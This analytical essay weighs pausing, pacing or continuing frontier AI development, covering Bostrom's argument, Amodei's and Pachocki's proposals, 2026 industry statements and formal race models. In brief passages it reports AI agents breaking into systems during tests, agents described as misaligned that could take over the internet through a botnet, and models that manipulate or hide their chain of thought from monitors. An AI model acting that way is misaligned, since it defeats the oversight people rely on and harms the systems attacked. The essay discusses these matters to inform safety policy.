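Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He lists more than a dozen ways a real pause could be worse than no pause, even when a perfect one would be good.

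A pause might come too early, when there is little to study, and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help. A badly written law might burden developers with paperwork without reducing the danger. Work might move to less scrupulous companies, less cooperative countries or secret programmes. If the law exempted national security, the most advanced AI would move from civilian companies to the armed forces, with less public oversight and more emphasis on weapons. A long pause might also create an overhang.

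An effective pause could cause other harms. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a surveillance system that governments could later use for other purposes. A temporary ban might also become permanent, because there would always be a reason to wait another year. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He worries about this most when a single body controls the timing, since competition would normally stop anyone from waiting forever.

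Bostrom presents these as possibilities and doesn't say how likely each one is. Several conflict, since a pause can't both drive all the work to other countries and stop it everywhere permanently. The list is more useful for designing a pause than for rejecting one. Bostrom thinks that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both might suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

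### Future generations and consent

In a footnote, Bostrom says that P can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Critics point out that the arithmetic used to justify a 97% chance of killing everyone also justifies killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Three per cent of 1,400 is 42, which is still more than 40. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer the certain deaths to the gamble, because about 250 million people would survive to have children and carry on human culture.

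He replied that the simple model doesn't show a 97% risk to be acceptable, only that life expectancy would rise. He said it leaves out fairness and people's dislike of large gambles, though the later models include some of this. He added that killing people at random may be morally different from letting a technology develop, even if the expected numbers are the same, and that the lottery would give people very unequal lives. These are reasons someone might reject the lottery, but they don't explain why a large risk of extinction should be tolerable, and large risks are still acceptable under the later models. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, even the most cautious version in the second table has AGI launched with a 21% chance that everyone dies.

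The model's result depends largely on leaving out future generations. In the worked example, launching after 9.4 years gives people alive today an expected 910 more years of life. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for their descendants, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk of extinction would fall from 19% to about 6%. Someone who cares mainly, but not only, about people alive today would therefore wait much longer than the model suggests.

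The mathematician Olle Häggström's first complaint in *Full speed ahead!* is about this omission. He notes that Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that future generations matter. He also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Readers come away thinking that humanity should hurry, and if they object, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

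Häggström also objects that counting years of healthy life leaves out most of what people want, including a future for humanity after their own deaths. He doubts that an ordinary person offered the chance to live to 1,000 would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030. He further objects that Bostrom does not discuss consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

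Consent is the harder objection to answer. A patient chooses surgery for himself, but the developer of a superintelligence would impose its risks on everyone. Although a ban would also bind people who never agreed to it, including dying patients who would gladly take the risk, a majority can lift a ban later, while extinction is permanent.

Answering critics online, Bostrom said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct. He treats it as one part of a fuller moral view and thinks it is worth finding out what each part implies. He had written earlier papers from the point of view of all future people, and he thought governments were even further from acting on that view than on the person-affecting one, since they spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. These are reasons to write the paper, but "swift to harbor, slow to berth"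 is advice about what to do, which needs support from more than one part of a moral view.

### Rivals that would carry on

The argument about lives applies no matter who builds superintelligence, provided that it is safe and everyone benefits, but the argument from authoritarian rivals is mainly about who wins the race.

Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". If one company held back, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", because AI has enormous economic and military value and nobody can enforce an agreement. He feared that those countries could then subjugate the democracies.

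Amodei wanted democracies to deny authoritarian countries chips and chip-making equipment, which would slow those countries down for a few years. The democracies could use part of that time to build AI more carefully, rather than going as fast as possible, and still finish comfortably ahead. Shared laws and industry standards would restrain the race between their own companies. He admitted that building carefully and staying ahead are in tension, and that American policymakers had largely rejected even these measures.

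American officials made the argument more bluntly in September 2026. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us." He wanted company leaders to meet with Congress and find a balance instead (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). Two days later he said that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent, who also ruled out a pause that month, said that the companies should answer for what they create. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Reuters for both remarks. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and suggested that winning would itself help deal with the risks (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026).

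Tegmark's idea of a suicide race implies that winning would not solve the problem of an AI that its own developer can't control. Chinese experts made the same point in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The argument is sound, even though China has an interest in persuading Americans not to race.

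Amodei's reasoning has a gap too. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that a government can oppress its own people without threatening anyone else's, so what matters is whether a country is aggressive, not whether it is authoritarian. The distinction is useful but not very reassuring, since a government can become more aggressive once it has the means. The essay is also oddly confident about what other governments would do. Amodei warns that tidy theories about how AI will behave often turn out to be wrong, and a tidy theory about how China would respond to an offer nobody has yet made could be wrong too. According to Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, by late September Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", which set him apart even from Xi Jinping.

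The officials' argument is strong against a one-sided slowdown but much weaker against one that includes China. It is also hard to reconcile with Bostrom's plan. He uses his models to argue for a pause just when AGI becomes possible, which is when a government that fears its rival would be least willing to allow one. Amodei proposes building a lead first and then using that time for safety work, but this works only if the lead is longer than the pause.

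## The case for slowing all leading developers together

Amodei's January plan needed a long lead because only one side would be slowing down. If all the leading developers slow down together, none of them has to use up a lead to be careful. The obstacle is that no company can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026).

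People who hold this view focus less on urging any one company to slow down than on building what all of them would need to slow down together. In June 2026, Anthropic listed the requirements for a real pause. Several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. None of these arrangements existed in June, and most still don't.

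### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

Anthropic published those requirements on June 4, in a post where it argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. It warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors catch up". Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This committed the company to very little, because it was an expectation rather than a promise and nobody could yet verify whether other developers had slowed down.

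Over the summer, AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and the danger began to look less theoretical. On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 within a week. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research.

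The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the text, thought it worked because people could therefore sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether the time had come. Signers did disagree in the comments he collected in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. One OpenAI researcher wanted to be ready for a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another signer at the same company opposed stopping.

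According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed the statement. These shares are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn, but they are clearly too small for the statement to be evidence that most people in the industry want a slowdown. The signers' seniority matters more than their number. They included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

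Calls for a coordinated slowdown became stronger in September. On September 3 the sponsors of three state AI safety laws backed coordinated pacing in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Three days later Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

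Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. Altman replied that he agreed, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). The four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia dissented (Parekh).

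In January, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable. The acceleration of AI research since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face changed his mind. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He still thought that rivals would carry on if one company stopped, but he now thought the danger was great enough to justify trying to get them to slow down too.

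On November 30 he published a second essay, in which he proposed legislation and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). In six months, the leading companies had gone from wanting the option of a slowdown to arguing about its terms.

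### What the extra time would be for

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Amodei still thinks a pause "made little sense back then", because nobody could say what they would do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He says using them to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

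Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. Amodei believes that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The delay would also give the public time to debate how society should use the technology.

Pachocki's essay contains a good example of what researchers might do with that time. OpenAI's main method for catching a misaligned model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out while working on a problem. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning during training, since doing so could teach a model to hide a bad plan instead of dropping it. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable, for three reasons:

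- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise.
- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- They can do more without writing any reasoning down.

He hopes to repair the method, partly by training monitors that directly examine the network's internal activity. He also expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how far developers can trust their monitoring. If so, a year spent on monitoring might delay the companies less than it seems, because they would have to do the work anyway.

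A month of safety research may also achieve more now than it did in 2023, because AI can do some of the work. In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude agents worked on the open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Even so, it makes Amodei's distinction between 2023 and 2026 more convincing.

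His distinction works less well for institutions. Anthropic points out that the inspection systems behind earlier arms treaties took decades to build, and adds that "we don't have that long". Governments did not need powerful models to start hiring inspectors or negotiating with China. Even if researchers had learned nothing about alignment from a pause in 2023, governments could have used it to begin that work three years sooner.

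Pachocki says the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence, for example to secure computer systems against attacks by other AIs. But if all the leading developers slow down, the most capable attacking systems will arrive later too. So the argument applies mainly to attackers outside the agreement and to weaknesses that today's models can already exploit. Pachocki also says that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

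### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, every frontier company gives a team of outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, the same kind of access as its employees to check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, the democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China.

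The first step, which slows nobody down, is meant to make the other two believable. Rivals have little reason to trust a company's promise to go slowly if they can't see whether the company is keeping it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) focused mainly on the second step and proposed five principles for American legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

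1. **Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess the risks whenever it begins to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, its internal use or its training.
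3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to accept them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A significantly more capable model would have to wait for a set period before helping to build its successors.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** A company could not train or release a model above certain levels of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

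Including training and internal use is an important change, because a law covering only products on sale would miss a model that a company uses internally to design its successor. Amodei also wants the government to follow a proper administrative process when it blocks models, so that officials can't make arbitrary decisions in secret.

The speed limit, the most unusual proposal, restricts how often AI can feed its own improvements back into AI research. If developers had to wait 14 days before using a new model for this research, a chain of models that each help build the next could have at most 26 links in a year, even if training took no time. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 90-day wait four. Researchers could keep working with older models during the wait, so progress would continue, but a sudden improvement in one model could not immediately speed up work on the next.

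The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic has adopted only 14. A 14-day wait will have little effect for now, because if a company takes three months between frontier models, two more weeks lengthen the cycle by at most about 15%. The wait would matter much more if automated research cut the cycle to a few weeks, which is what Amodei wants to prevent.

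A company could weaken the speed limit by making many improvements, each too small to count as significant. It could also call its work safety research, since Anthropic still lets a new model do safety and security work during the 14 days. That exception makes sense, but safety research is hard to separate from other AI research. Pachocki says that progress on alignment has generally been closely tied to progress in AI as a whole, and gives the example of training models on human feedback, which made early AI assistants possible. Somebody inside the company would have to judge which work counts as safety research, which is one reason the third principle matters to the fourth.

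*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei would combine these rules with chip controls like those he proposed in January. That is hard to reconcile with his third step, because he would be asking China to help set the pace while trying to hold China back.

Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January at the earliest. The company says that no incident prompted the delay and that it may extend it if its safety work isn't ready. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

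These measures partly answer Marcus, who said in June that Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take. Anthropic has now taken a small version of that option, alone. Its shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement, which suggests that investors do not punish every delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of what they would do after a year.

### The case for a moratorium

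Some of the people most worried about superintelligence think that pacing concedes too much. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. More than 800 people signed at the start, as The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported. The list later grew to more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety.

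Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, went through the July statement clause by clause. He was glad it existed but thought it far too mild. He says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it in that way.

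Bostrom would presumably reply that closing a bridge only inconveniences people, while delaying superintelligence lets some of them die. But the bridge comparison still holds as long as the danger is worse than the delay, and at the higher figures in Soares's range nearly everyone would think it is.

Soares's objection to buying time is harder to answer. The July signers wanted time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, and he doubts either could restrain a superintelligent system that was improving itself. Suppose developers are two years from building such a system and ten years from knowing how to control it. Halving the speed of AI development would give them four years, so they would still reach superintelligence six years too early. Pacing helps only if the safety work can be finished in the time it provides. A moratorium can last until that work is finished, which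 is why Soares wanted the signers to ask for an option to stop.

Amodei's fifth principle partly answers this, because it would also block a model whose safety had not kept up. If regulators applied it strictly and safety work stalled, pacing would become a halt. But Amodei would let training continue unless officials or evaluators found the risk unacceptable, whereas the Future of Life Institute would forbid superintelligence until there was wide agreement among scientists and the public. Its requirement of public agreement comes close to Häggström's demand for majority consent.

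A moratorium would have serious drawbacks. It would delay the benefits of AI, surrender the American lead, and hurt industry and financial markets. It would also risk the oppressive enforcement that Bostrom fears, and inspectors might leak secrets. Some who propose a halt admit all of this and still consider a halt better than racing to superintelligence. The drawbacks also depend on what is banned. The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban covers only superintelligence, so researchers could keep using existing AI systems to look for new drugs.

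Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

The first reason, like the American officials' version of it, is a weak argument against a halt that China joins. If no agreement with China is possible, Amodei's own third step fails too. The second is a reason to end a moratorium eventually, but not a reason to avoid starting one. His case therefore rests mostly on the third reason. If a year or two of careful work would make superintelligence safe, pacing is clearly better than a moratorium, because it brings the benefits sooner and asks less of governments. If it wouldn't, pacing only postpones the disaster. Nobody knows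 how long the work will take, which is a reason to prefer rules that depend on results over rules that depend on dates.

Some proposals fall between the two camps. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040. It would do so by slowing research, requiring companies to disclose more and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Altman and Brockman's proposal would limit how intelligent AI may become, as a moratorium would, but they expect to raise the limit over time.

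### Companies that race while asking for restraint

The media scholar Dave Karpf objects to relying on AI companies to police themselves, and Anthropic's own measures show why people worry about this. Parekh notes that Amodei describes them as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic set its own waiting period at less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei recommends that the law require, and it can drop the waiting period whenever a competitor gets too close.

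Amodei largely agrees with the objection. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company that refuses to cooperate can endanger everyone, however careful the others are. He therefore argues for legislation. But a company that proposes rules for its own industry may favour rules it already satisfies, and Anthropic already had embedded evaluators when it asked Congress to require them. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that there must be AI expertise which the AI companies don't own. Without it, a government could hardly tell whether a proposed rule is good or merely suits the company proposing it.

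David Sacks made a blunter complaint in June, in a post that Outlook Business quotes. He said that Anthropic had warned that recursive self-improvement could end humanity, had raced ahead anyway, and was therefore asking the government to save people from Anthropic. This fairly describes a company caught in a prisoner's dilemma, which can consistently want every developer to slow down while refusing to slow down alone. But a company that was merely caught in a race would try to keep up, while Anthropic tries to lead.

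Amodei defends this with what he calls the "race to the top". He says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and then using competition to spread them, rather than rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Other companies can copy the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. When someone turns down rival offers and joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the rivals so. He says that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

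Amodei admits that setting an example on safety works better for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is therefore running two races and drawing its rivals into both, one towards better safety practices and the other towards superintelligence. If the industry's best practices are still far from good enough, as he thinks they are, the gain in safety isn't worth the faster race to superintelligence. He also notes Amodei's concession that a company can set an example from second place, though with less influence.

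Both effects are probably real, and the question is which is larger. Amodei's main evidence for the first is that competitors copy some of Anthropic's practices after recruits talk to them, but this doesn't show that the copying makes AI much safer. The evidence that Anthropic is moving quickly is better. The Straits Times reports that METR, a non-profit evaluator, found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz says it does so only sometimes.

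A binding legal limit on the pace of AI development would make this dispute much less important, since a company could then lead without pushing its rivals to go faster than the law allowed. Until such a limit exists, Anthropic's defence depends on whether it uses its position to get one passed, and whether it slows down when the limit applies to Anthropic too.

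## How competition lowers safety: what the formal models show

Anthropic's case for staying in front depends on how its rivals respond to what it does. Since 2013, philosophers and economists have studied such responses with small mathematical models. Each model has a few competitors, a prize for finishing first, and a risk of disaster that rises when they hurry. The modellers look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, both sides racing is an equilibrium, although both would be better off if they both held back.

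### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. It has four rules:

- Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum.
- Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first.
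- That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety. Otherwise there is a disaster.

Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, so its score, capability minus safety, is 0.3. A second team has a capability of 0.7 and chooses a safety level of 0.3, so it scores 0.4 and wins. The chance of disaster is then 70%, compared with 40% if the first team had won.

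A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's enmity. With an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

Enmity in this sense can be low even between countries at war. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) recalls how Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, reacted to the idea that an atomic bomb might make the ocean explode. Compton wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The project continued after calculations put the risk just below the three in a million he was willing to accept.

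If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses the same safety:

s = μ / (e × n)

Here μ is the highest possible capability, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. If the result is more than 1, the teams are completely safe. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to beat its rivals, but its AI is also more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. The formula gives the point where these effects balance. Doubling either the number of teams or their enmity halves their safety.

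Armstrong and colleagues also model teams that know only their own capabilities and teams that know everyone's. If the highest capability is 1, so that dropping all precautions is worth as much as the largest possible advantage in skill, their formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
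| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk. Adding teams nearly always raises it too, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than risk-taking. If the highest possible capability is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams skimp on safety under these conditions, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

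Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak makes up for it by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions. This may not be a good argument against letting outsiders report how far each company has got, because the teams in this model choose only once and so can't use what they learn to check that a rival is keeping a promise. In models where they can, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain.

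### The lead divided by the enmity

The case where everyone's capability is known is the most useful for thinking about a slowdown, because the result depends on only two numbers. Call the leader's safety s and its lead over the runner-up Δ. To finish first, the runner-up must choose a safety at least Δ below the leader's, so its chance of a safe success is at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, which the runner-up values at s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile if

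s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The runner-up's expected payoff is 0.2 whether it overtakes or not, so it has no reason to try. Halving the lead cuts the leader's safety to 0.2, halving the enmity raises it to 0.8, and halving both leaves it at 0.4.

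Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss institutional reform, but their formula can be applied to it. If the leader slows down while its government sets up courts and regulators that would restrain whoever wins, it loses some of its lead, but its rival has less to fear from losing, so enmity falls too. In this model, the slowdown makes the leader safer only if enmity falls by a larger proportion than the lead. If safety starts at 0.4, giving up a quarter of the lead to halve enmity raises it to 0.6, while giving up half the lead to cut enmity by a quarter lowers it to about 0.27.

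Reform is easier in two situations. If the lead is already larger than the enmity, the leader is completely safe and can give up the difference without becoming less safe. If both competitors slow down equally, the lead stays the same and any fall in enmity makes the leader safer.

Institutions can also raise safety without reducing enmity. If a law required both teams to have a safety of at least 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.2 could raise its own safety to 0.7, even with enmity still at 0.5, because the runner-up could no longer lower its safety enough to overtake it. A government that can enforce such a minimum therefore doesn't need to reconcile the competitors first. Enmity matters much more between countries, where nobody can easily enforce a minimum.

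### Whether more competitors make the race worse

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI. When more companies enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. The risk of disaster therefore rises even if the industry has no more chips or researchers than before.

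Once there are more than a critical number of companies, they race even though achieving AGI has become a bad bet. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster in which every company loses 100, and that otherwise the winner gains 40. If only one company could build AGI, it would choose not to, because its expected loss would be 2. But if three rivals are going ahead anyway, a company that stays out has an expected loss of 30. Joining as an equal competitor gives it a one-in-four chance of winning and reduces its expected loss to 23. It would still join if its entry raised the risk of disaster from 30% to 36%.

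Giving every company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it raises the risk of disaster once AGI arrives on one side of the critical number and lowers it on the other. According to an explanation by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, extra resources are more likely to improve safety when there are few companies, because each company can then pursue both speed and safety. Restricting computing power could therefore reduce safety when there are few companies. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

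That advice is a problem for defenders of gradual reform, because having fewer companies may be safer but also leaves fewer people in control of AGI, which is what the reformers fear. The model measures the risk of an accident but leaves out the risk that someone uses AGI to rule as a tyrant.

Having fewer companies might not be safer, either. Polborn, the third economist on the same paper, had reached nearly the opposite result a year earlier. In his 2025 model, players choose how tightly to restrict a dangerous technology, and the chance of disaster depends only on the least careful player. Everyone ends up copying the most reckless player, since being more careful would lower their chance of winning without making anyone safer. But if players fear disaster much more than they want to win, recklessness is worst with two players. With more players, loosening restrictions slightly is less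 likely to change who wins, so it is less tempting.

The two results differ because an extra company has a different effect in each model. In the later model, it takes a share of the industry's resources and spends more of that share on speed. In the earlier one, it adds no danger unless it is the most reckless company. The break-ins of summer 2026 suggest that any company's AI could cause a catastrophe. If so, an extra company adds some danger even when it isn't the most reckless, which is a reason to prefer the later model.

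*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a common rule that set the best pace for the group, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%. Without the rule, the risk would be 53% with two companies and 81% with four.

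The companies go too fast because a head start takes business from the others, and because each company counts only its own share of the losses that its speed might cause. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. If companies still competed for the prize but each took full account of the danger it created, the risk would fall to 33%. So most of the danger comes from the two causes acting together.

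The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements. Gan also sets the strength of competition so that companies race at the speed assumed in the example. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be for companies to race that fast, but it can't show that competition is that strong.

Gan's model raises a practical problem for safety rules that don't limit how fast companies develop AI. If every company spent 25% of its computing power on safety research instead of 5%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, because the companies would respond by racing faster. On September 29, 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. In the model, such an agreement can make AI safer but doesn't slow the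 race.

### Whether one company's restraint spreads

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company that credibly commits to going slower can make its rivals slow down too. The rivals go fast largely to keep up, so once they know the company will go slower, they can slow down without lowering their chance of winning, and spend more on safety. All of the companies may end up better off. This model supports Anthropic's hope of leading by example better than any of the others.

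The commitment has to be believable, though, because a rival that expects the company to speed up again as soon as its lead shrinks has no reason to relax. Anthropic's recent measures are experiments, so they are not that kind of commitment.

Gan finds that even a believable commitment can have the opposite effect. When one company slows down a little, each rival becomes more likely to win. That gives it more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But it also brings the rival closer to an even chance of winning, where a small head start changes the odds most, and that is a reason to speed up. The first effect is larger only if

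prize / value of a company without the prize > N × (N − 2)

where N is the number of companies. With two companies this is always true. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times what a company would be worth without it, and with four it has to be worth more than eight times as much. Restraint is therefore more likely to spread in a two-company race for an enormous prize than in a crowded market where the losers also do well.

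In Gan's model, companies would also slow to the pace they would have chosen together if they all published their research findings immediately, because none could get ahead. Real open-source releases come too late and leave out too much to have this effect. Publishing everything would also help foreign rivals, an effect the model doesn't include.

### When holding back is in a country's own interest

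The models of countries start from the prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out exactly when two countries are in one. Each country chooses normal or accelerated development. The winner gets A, the loser gets B, and if either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that accelerates. If its rival is careful, a country that accelerates raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the value of that advantage is greater than the cost:

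(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2, accelerating brings an advantage of 1.8. When the harm is 1, both countries accelerate, though both would be better off if both were careful. When the harm is 3, each prefers to be careful as long as the other is, so the game is a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reached a stag hunt by making cooperation more valuable, whereas here it results from making the disaster worse.

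In this model, a country never holds back alone, however high the cost c. If its rival accelerates, both countries bear c whether or not the first country accelerates too, so holding back only lowers its chance of winning.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) builds a theory on this point. Abraham, Kavner and Moon model countries before a race starts, when mutual restraint is still possible, while Tan models two competitors who are already racing and must decide when to deploy AGI. If a catastrophe would hurt both equally no matter who caused it, its size doesn't affect either competitor's choice between deploying and waiting. A worse catastrophe therefore deters neither of them, and they deploy in more situations where deployment does more harm than good. To stop this, Tan proposes making developers liable for the damage they cause, or requiring the winner to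 share the prize.

Tan makes the strong assumptions that the loser gets almost nothing and that waiting doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. If a competitor that waits can persuade its rival to wait too, the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, because they don't change the prize for winning. The break-ins of 2026 only partly fit this prediction. They didn't end the race, but they helped change Amodei's mind about a coordinated slowdown.

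*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives a more hopeful answer for countries that fear losing control of superintelligence. In its model, two countries each choose once whether to race or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A country that pauses is less likely to win but still can, so it can reduce the danger on its own. That is impossible in the models of Tan and of Abraham and colleagues.

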